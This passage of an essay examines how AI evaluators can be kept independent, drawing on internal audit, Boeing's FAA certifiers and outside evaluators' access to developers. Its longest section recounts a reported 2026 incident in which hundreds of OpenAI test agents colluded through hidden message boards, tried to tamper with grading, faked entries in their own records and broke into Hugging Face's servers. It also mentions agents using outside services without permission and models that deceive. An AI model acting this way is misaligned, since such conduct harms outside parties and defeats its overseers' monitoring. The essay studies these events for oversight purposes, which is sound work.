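
Finally, Schuett argues that worried employees could confide in the auditors, who could take a concern to the board without any secrets leaving the company. This idea looks more useful now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their contacts with outsiders. An evaluator who only wanted a second opinion on a test could have gone to an auditor instead of an outsider. An auditor would have been less help to Mikita Balesni, who was trying to get several companies to agree on a common commitment.

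Schuett also sets out three limits, one of which is that audits can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. Schuett suspects that auditors would have found flaws in the methods and delayed the launch by further weeks or months. He argues that a delay can still be in the company's interest, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because a wrong answer in a demonstration embarrasses a company immediately, while a dangerous ability may cause no visible trouble for months.

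Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors, and the benefits of internal audit depend on who does the job. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and training some AI governance experts as auditors.

The article does not propose rules for appointing, paying or removing a developer's head of audit. This is its main gap, because those rules largely determine how easily managers can capture the auditors.

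### Designing the function

Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions that Schuett left open. They compare options for four decisions a developer would have to make.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as who approves a release | Audits of models reveal danger most directly, but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
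| Staffing | Employees; employees plus outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside; outsiders are more credible |
| Frequency | Yearly; two to four times a year; one-off reviews; continuous automated checks | Frequent audits are more current, but take up more of the safety teams' time |
| Access | Policies; written procedures; interviews and incident records; models, code and logs | Auditors who see less can vouch for less, but wider access raises the risk of theft |

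Governance audits are the cheapest kind and stay valid the longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that was hacked in 2017. It had risk registers and incident policies but had not fixed a known flaw in its software. An AI developer could likewise have an excellent rule about who approves a launch while its monitoring system fails to record half of what its models do.

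The study finds that the most flexible way to staff internal audit is to keep a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. Auditors who used to work on safety would need to wait before auditing their old team's work. A young company could also start with an outside firm. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

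Audit frequency is harder to get right. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model came out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit could miss three releases in a row. Even a rapid one-off review takes six to eight weeks, which is longer than OpenAI took between its first warning about Astra and the launch. Auditors therefore can't realistically be the last check before a launch. They can find out afterwards whether the evaluators had enough time, and managers who expect that question may be less likely to cut testing short. Automated checks could help by recording when evaluators received the final model and who changed a threshold, and by sending every exception straight to the head of audit.

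How useful an audit is depends largely on the auditors' access. Auditors who read only policies and procedures can confirm that sensible rules exist. They need interviews and incident records to find out whether people follow those rules, and access to models or logs to check the technical results. At an AI developer, an auditor who could not talk privately to evaluators would probably never learn that a test had been shortened.

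### Does any developer have one?

In 2024, Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, though some might have had one without making it public. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its safety framework. Alphabet and Meta have ordinary internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do, but those auditors may not examine tests of AI models for biological weapons or hacking risks.

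Anthropic has a partly similar arrangement, in which an internal stress-testing team reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. But neither that team nor the employees who criticise Anthropic's Risk Reports are auditors appointed by the board.

European rules may push developers further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As Gomez and colleagues explain, the code requires each company to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar body, that the company is managing the most serious risks properly. The code leaves the structure to the company, so a developer could comply with a well-protected head of audit or with a much weaker arrangement.

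### How Boeing employees certify aircraft

Internal auditors have the board's support. Boeing's certifiers also have the support of a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). US law has allowed the government to delegate some aviation safety work since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA expanded a system called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets it delegate the work to a whole company. Boeing joined in 2009. An expert panel set out the rules in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024).

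1. The FAA checks that the company has enough staff, experience and facilities, and approves its manual of procedures.
2. The company selects employees for a special unit. They stay on its payroll, and many also do ordinary work for it.
3. When the company designs an aircraft, it proposes how it will prove that the design meets each safety requirement. The FAA keeps some of these items for its own staff and leaves the rest to the unit.
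4. The company's other engineers run the tests and write up the evidence. A certifier from the unit reviews it and either approves it on the FAA's behalf or refuses.
5. The FAA supervises the unit, and the company audits its certifiers' work every year.

On large airliners, the unit routinely handles more than 90% of the work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. The government delegates so much because it can't easily hire enough people of its own and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the case for in-house AI evaluators is similar.

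While Boeing's certifiers act for the FAA, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it. No AI evaluator has a comparable status. But Boeing still employs the certifiers while they do this work, and some of them spend the rest of the week working for the managers whose designs they may have to reject.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

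Boeing told the FAA at least twice that pilots' manuals and training did not need to mention MCAS, because it operated only far outside normal flight. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, pointed out that MCAS had activated during normal flight on both aircraft that crashed. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also judged that Boeing's certifiers were not independent enough.

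Delegation contributed to the failure because the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to tell it which parts of the design needed attention. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, Boeing's engineers largely hid technical details about changes to the system from their FAA counterparts, and the engineers who assessed the system's safety for Boeing failed to flag fatal flaws.

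But delegation doesn't fully explain why the 737 MAX was certified. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's behest. Those experts were government employees, but their independence from Boeing didn't stop their managers from overruling them. The inspector general also blamed the FAA's weak guidance about adding new technology to older aircraft designs. Even a perfectly independent certifier might have approved MCAS if given an incomplete description of it.

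### Surveys of pressure

Boeing and the FAA have asked certifiers about pressure several times, so aviation is a rare case where outsiders can see numbers from before and after a reform.

The House Transportation Committee published the results of a 2016 Boeing survey, and Aviation Week compared later surveys from 2019 and 2022. Between those two surveys, the FAA itself questioned some certifiers, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* and Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. Boeing has described a 2025 survey without giving percentages.

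| Year | Survey | Reported pressure or interference | Worried about reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing; about 1,000 certifiers, 60% answered | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2021 | FAA; 32 certifiers | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence | No figure |
| 2022 | Outside firm for Boeing; about 1,000 certifiers, 71% answered | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2025 | Boeing; more than 900 employees, 62% answered | "Statistically significant improvement" since 2022 | No figure |

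AviationPros gives 44% instead of 40.1% for pressure in 2019. The FAA's 35% represents only about 11 people, so their accounts are more useful than the percentage. According to CBS News, one told the FAA they had to sit down with a manager and explain a refusal, and indicated that the company had then looked for another certifier. Others told the FAA that the pressure wasn't necessarily overt and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule. BloombergQuint noted that none of the comments in the FAA's letter alleged a breach of safety regulations.

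An AI developer could look for a favorable opinion in the same way. If one evaluator interprets an ambiguous score on a biology test as a sign of danger, a manager can ask a more lenient colleague to look at it. A record of every evaluator who saw the result, and what each concluded, would make this much harder to hide.

Reported interference fell so much between 2019 and 2022 that some of the drop is probably real, but it is a poor measure of how well the reforms worked. Boeing ran the first survey itself and hired an outside firm for the second, and that firm worked with the FAA on new questions. In 2022, 29% of certifiers didn't respond, and they may have included some of the most frightened.

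About 170 of those who answered in 2022 worried about retaliation, compared with about 100 who had perceived interference. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the survey, said that around 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report such fears. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the result terrible after everything that had happened. Dostert has the better argument, because a certifier's silence can leave a dangerous flaw in an aircraft, which is worse than the financial loss an ordinary employee's silence may cause.

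### The 2020 law and its results

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it unlawful for superiors to interfere with certifiers, gave the FAA the power to approve each new certifier, and required the FAA to provide certifiers with advisers. The head of Boeing's unit said that every certifier now had at least one named contact at the FAA.

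The act defines interference as either blatant or egregious behaviour, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think was intended as improper influence, or giving certifiers duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. The first definition covers a manager who shouts at a certifier, but it fits less well when the manager says nothing and recommends someone else for promotion.

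In 2021 Boeing itself separated the unit's management from the company's design engineers, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom certifiers could consult. To maintain pressure on Boeing, the FAA renewed its authorisation for three years instead of the usual five.

The act also required the expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its 2024 report found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish certifiers through their salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. A certifier's company supervisor controlled pay and career prospects, and took part in the yearly review of the certifier's work for the FAA. Some certifiers described unwanted changes to their assignments after they raised concerns. Others told the panel they had not received an expected raise, according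 to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said that it strictly prohibits retaliation.

Some Boeing engineers had new supervisors only "on paper" and still answered to their old ones. An AI developer's organisation chart could mislead in the same way, since outsiders can't see who actually assigns the work. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of whether its reforms were working. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifiers and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

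In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA (2025), a certifier had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, but a Boeing employee from outside the certifier's unit pressured the certifier to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine also covered hundreds of quality violations and actions connected with the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Government accident investigators blamed the blowout on Boeing's manufacturing and oversight and on ineffective FAA inspections and audits (Michigan Public, 2025).

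The law didn't stop managers and colleagues from pressuring the certifier, even though Congress had passed it almost three years earlier, or more. But the certifier had reached an unwelcome conclusion, and the FAA learned about the pressure and acted. The FAA didn't say in its announcement whether the certifier gave in.

The fine is weak evidence that the new law had an effect, because the FAA already punished such pressure under the old rules. In August 2020, before the act passed, it announced proposed penalties of $1.25 million that covered undue pressure on certifiers in South Carolina, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2020). The new fine is also too small to worry Boeing. The FAA said $3.1 million was the most it could impose, but Boeing took in that much revenue about every 25 minutes in 2024.

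The law probably made crude interference rarer and easier to report. It did much less about pay and careers, which Boeing still controlled. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the law, because Boeing was reorganising at the same time and two fatal crashes had given everyone a reason to behave better.

AI evaluators in the United States would be in a weaker position, even with the same formal protections. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft or decline to renew Boeing's authorisation, but no US agency licenses AI models, so evaluators have no regulator behind them that could refuse or revoke a developer's licence.

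### Caputo's proposal

Caputo proposed in 2024 that AI developers copy the protections of independent government agencies, such as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only for cause. The bank funds itself largely with interest on government securities, so Congress can't threaten its budget each year. These protections make it harder for a president to pressure the bank into setting low interest rates before an election.

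Caputo applied the idea to OpenAI's Preparedness team and Safety Advisory Group. Their members would be protected from removal, the board would have to ratify their appointments, and the company would set aside money for them that didn't depend on its growth. Caputo also noted that the advisory group's membership rotates every year, which leaves little time to build experience.

Removal protection is valuable, but Boeing's experience suggests that it covers too little. A manager who can't dismiss a certifier can still deny them a raise. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier would object to a launch only if the expected loss were no more than $200,000. Removal protection cut the expected cost of dismissal to $150,000, so the evaluator would object. But if the evaluator also faces a 20% chance of losing $1 million in future raises and share grants, the expected cost rises to $350,000,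 and the evaluator stays quiet. The protection would therefore have to cover pay, promotion and reassignment too. OpenAI broke up several safety teams by moving people to other jobs, and a rule against dismissal would not have prevented that.

Someone also has to decide whether a dismissal has a valid cause, and OpenAI decided this itself when it dismissed its three researchers. Even legal protection can fail if nobody enforces it quickly. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission without claiming any of the causes the law allowed. Caputo had already noted that US courts were turning against independent agencies. The courts' objection concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't apply to a private company. A company can write removal protection into an employment contract, for example by requiring a vote of the board's safety committee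 before a dismissal takes effect.

Board approval of appointments has more precedent. Boards already authorise the appointment of heads of audit, and the FAA approves Boeing's certifiers. Directors could not practically interview every evaluator, but they could approve the head of evaluation and the members of the advisory group. Ratification alone is a weak check if the chief executive offers only one candidate. It also works only if the board is willing to disagree with the chief executive, and OpenAI's directors lost such a dispute in 2023. WorldCom's audit committee acted on Cooper's warning, but that warning concerned a fraud, which is much easier to judge than an uncertain forecast about a model.

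A separate budget would prevent executives from refusing a safety team's requests whenever money or chips were short. The Columbia disaster investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have its own funding for much the same reason. At an AI developer, the budget would need to guarantee computing power as well as money, and to state the amount more precisely than OpenAI did in its promise to its Superalignment team. But a good budget alone doesn't make people independent. The expert panel found that Boeing gave its certifiers enough facilities and support, but some still feared for their pay.

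Caputo's plan leaves out two protections that mattered in these cases. Boeing's certifiers can contact a named official outside the company, while the safety teams in Caputo's plan would report to the board. The plan also has no rule on how much time evaluators get to test a model, so even a well-protected team could receive one a week before launch.

### Would protected teams be slow and out of touch?

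Caputo considers slower decisions an acceptable drawback. A president and an independent agency are both supposed to serve the public, but an AI developer's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. Caputo therefore sees an even stronger reason to protect the people at a developer who look after the public good.

How much delay a company should expect depends mostly on what the protected people do. Auditors who study past launches would take up some of the evaluators' time but would rarely hold up a release. Gomez and colleagues expect the most friction from audits of the models themselves, which can force evaluators to repeat tests before a launch. Protecting an evaluator's job adds no step to the process. It may still lead to more delays, because evaluators would raise objections they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but the company employs them to raise such objections.

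The worry that separated evaluators will lose touch with engineers is better supported. After Boeing separated its certifiers from the design organisation, some certifiers and other engineers told the expert panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, partly because a heated argument might look like interference. Certifiers outside Washington state felt isolated. The panel also thought that poor information sharing during the design phase might be harming the engineering. An AI developer that put its evaluators in a separate building and treated every disagreement as interference could expect similar problems.

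Closeness had not prevented the 737 MAX crashes, however, and the panel didn't recommend returning the certifiers to their old managers. It wanted Boeing to make clear that certifiers could advise and mentor other engineers without anyone interfering in the certifiers' decisions. It also suggested considering whether to remove company supervisors from the yearly review of certifiers' work for the FAA.

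A developer could similarly give auditors and evaluators different protections. A small audit team can work at a distance from the people who build the models, because it doesn't need to hear about every odd result on the day it appears. The team could have a fixed budget, a head whom the board appoints and pays, and members who have no prospect of moving into research management. Evaluators need to stay close to the people who build the models, so their protection would depend on who decides their pay and their next job.

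## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the developer for a salary or promotion, so avoids much of the pressure that Boeing's certifiers describe. But the developer still owns the model, keeps the records and decides who enters the building. The evaluator's findings therefore depend on the access level, meaning how much of the model, its records and the company they may examine.

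### Six levels of access

A few years ago, most outsiders could only send questions to a model and read the answers. Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also needed to examine and modify a model's inner workings, and to read documents about how the company had built and tested it. Some developers have since given outsiders more access, and there are now roughly six levels of it.

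The lowest level of access is the public interface, which customers already use, so giving it to evaluators adds little security risk. Evaluators can learn from it what an ordinary user, or a patient criminal, could get out of the model. They can't always tell whether a model that fails a dangerous question lacks the knowledge or is refusing. They can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can also see the probability that the model assigns to each next word can estimate the risk without waiting for the answer to appear.

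Developers can also give evaluators versions of a model without the usual safeguards, so they can measure what a thief could do with it, or a customer who got around the filters. Evaluators still can't be sure that the model isn't underperforming on purpose. These versions are dangerous if they leak, and hacking tests can go wrong even when evaluators are careful. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had used real outside accounts and services without permission during the institute's tests. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing after Claude models reached real systems. It had resumed by the end of August, with stronger barriers, live monitoring and stricter rules for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

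The next level is the model's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, which developers often hide from customers. This text can show why a model broke a rule, although the model may leave out part of its thinking. Competitors could use it to train their own models, so companies limit how much evaluators may publish. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, cut some longer extracts from its 2025 report on GPT-5, which OpenAI had reviewed. Sato, of METR, wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions.

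Access to a model's internals means access to its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and to the activity inside it as it works. Evaluators with this access can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. They may still not know how the model's behaviour arose in training. This level of access is the riskiest for the developer, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work in secure rooms on the company's premises, or submit experiments to run on the company's computers.

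Training and incident records can show whether a model had already seen the test questions and what it did when nobody was testing it, but the company usually picks the records. In a 2025 pilot, METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and a draft critique by the company's stress-testing team. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have caught a developer trying to game the review. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of a later Anthropic report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Records like these could help competitors if an evaluator lost them. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

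At the deepest level of access, evaluators interview staff and watch them work. They may learn that a manager cut a test short, or that everyone ignores a written rule. They won't hear what employees are afraid to mention. Evaluators who spend months in the office also learn many secrets, and may come to trust the developer as much as its employees do.

A company can give outsiders a later level of access without the earlier ones, for example by showing them incident records but not letting them run the model. Even deep access does not guarantee a reliable check. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

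### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed public account of what outsiders can do with incident records concerns the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

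From July 7, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a string of data proving it had got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. About 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on OpenAI's "highly-persistent internal model", an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

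OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store, Artifactory, where some noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the names of folders. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this message board. By July 13, about 1,200 had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

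The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They didn't cheat this way because they had read the paper describing the test and expected a second check, by a program that would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

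Instead, the agents spent days trying to make cheating look honest. They built easier copies of the target programs, tried to tamper with the grading, and looked for ways to falsify their own records. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the group.

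On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and by that afternoon one of them could run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In total, about 700 agents took part. They were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that could show how the scoring worked. Many of the agents' runs ended abruptly early on July 12, and the last meaningful attack came on July 13.

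Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed that two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, would investigate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Six of the investigators' seven questions closely matched METR's list, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behaviour.

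OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days, but it invited the investigators back twice, after they reported that their data was incomplete.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 280 | Unknown at the time |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Over 90% |

The investigators found the gap by taking random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board.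 In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in their data.

Many outside reviews could use this check. A company that chooses records in good faith can still leave out most of what happened. OpenAI's first selection covered less than a third of the events, and investigators who accepted it would have written a confident but incomplete report.

Their access led to findings that went well beyond OpenAI's first account. The public had believed that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the main motive was to understand the scoring rather than to steal answers. They didn't discover until their third visit that agents had learned to display one command in their records while running another.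 At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. All the false entries they saw were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on August 5. It published a 37-page report on August 26, the same day METR released its 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside work informed the company's analysis and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

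### The limits of the investigation

The agreement barred the investigators from examining several of the questions that matter most for preventing another attack: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were any good. OpenAI also set the dates the agreement covered. The agreement excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training, which had been going on since May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

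The team also couldn't run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, but it prevented the team from repeating any of the events under different conditions.

Three people had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. Sol had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues reported that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. They caught some errors, expected others to remain, and could not rule out that Sol had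 misled them on purpose.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators reported that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. OpenAI reviewed several drafts and suggested changes, including to emphasis and tone.

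The investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgment during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The commercial pressure on them was weaker than the pressure on employees, because nobody could fire them, but they still wanted to be invited back.

Readers on the forum page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the small team, the narrow questions and the use of a participating model as an analyst. One wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether METR could return. The same reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team come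 back for more data.

OpenAI chose what the outsiders could investigate, as its critics say. The harshest criticism, that it fully controlled the report, goes too far, because a company with that much control is unlikely to have allowed the finding that 700 of its agents joined an attack. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

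### Who gets access now

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the American center found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. But a developer can decline to give them a model. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision worried British officials.

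Apollo Research, a London group, tests whether models scheme against the people who use or train them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because the model deceived people so readily. Anthropic, which was free to reject the advice, published it in the system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in the final version.

A developer can't legally turn away the European Commission. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents about general-purpose AI models. If those aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and fine a company that refuses. The law mainly concerns models that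 companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Time | Company's control over publication | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Varies by model | Depends on each agreement | The developer |
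| Apollo Research | Early versions of models | Varies by model | Results often appear in the developer's system card | The developer |
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Incident records, raw reasoning, interviews | Six days on site | Could redact anything non-public | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, from August 2026 | Internal tools, records, interviews | Over 11 weeks for the first assessment | Redactions, but no veto | Anthropic |
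| European Commission | Documents and the model, including source code | Set by the Commission | No veto, though the law protects trade secrets | The Commission |

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its work has since become more ambitious. In October 2026, for example, it reported that two outsiders with three weeks of deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

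### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. The next month, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

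Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms come from a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

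In its first large assessment with this access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 on OpenAI's premises. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

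METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. For this report, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is broader than the narrow categories it described in October. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

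Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument. That is still better than trusting Anthropic, since METR has no shares to protect and no model to sell. But another expert can't check METR's reasoning without the same access.

The deeper access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible, though more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),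 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

METR published its disagreement under its own name. An employee who noticed the same difference could have raised it inside the company, but would have needed permission to publish it.

### What insiders and outsiders can each find

Insiders can test a model while the company is still training it, whereas METR's team reached OpenAI 16 days after the last attack on Hugging Face. Testing early helps only if insiders look for problems. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards for about two months before the attack, and two outside researchers, not the company, made the boards on the German wiki public.

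Employees usually see more than outside evaluators do. METR's team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each set of records, so it needed to know that the records existed. At Anthropic the gap in access is now much smaller, at least for the risks that METR studies, but employees can still investigate a strange result for months after the outside evaluators have left.

Employees know how their own tools work, while outsiders can misunderstand simple things. On its first two visits to OpenAI, METR's team thought that "PHASEONE" meant a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on the third that it was an agent's name. But outsiders can compare companies. For a report in spring 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, read their visible reasoning and saw non-public evidence from each company. The companies approved which of that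 evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. An employee of one company would rarely see its rivals' evidence, and might not realise that they all had the same problem. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Outside evaluators can speak more freely than employees, though their contracts limit what they can say. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had withheld most of its best evidence, while an employee who did the same would risk dismissal. But SB 53 protects an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the California attorney general, and it does not give outside evaluators the same protection. Outsiders who want to be invited back may also choose their words carefully, as METR's team admitted.

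Most of all, outside evaluators need help from insiders. METR's team spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. One of them helped the team check almost 19 million entries that it had not received. OpenAI staff also retrieved exact times for 20 of the agents' actions, which let the team test its reconstructed timeline. Several told the team that these models generally tended to create message boards, which was information from outside the period under investigation.

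Nolan noted that OpenAI was also criticised for giving METR so little time and access. OpenAI later dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact for the investigation. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the next contact may check answers with a lawyer first. Outsiders would then learn less, even if they had the same access under their contract.

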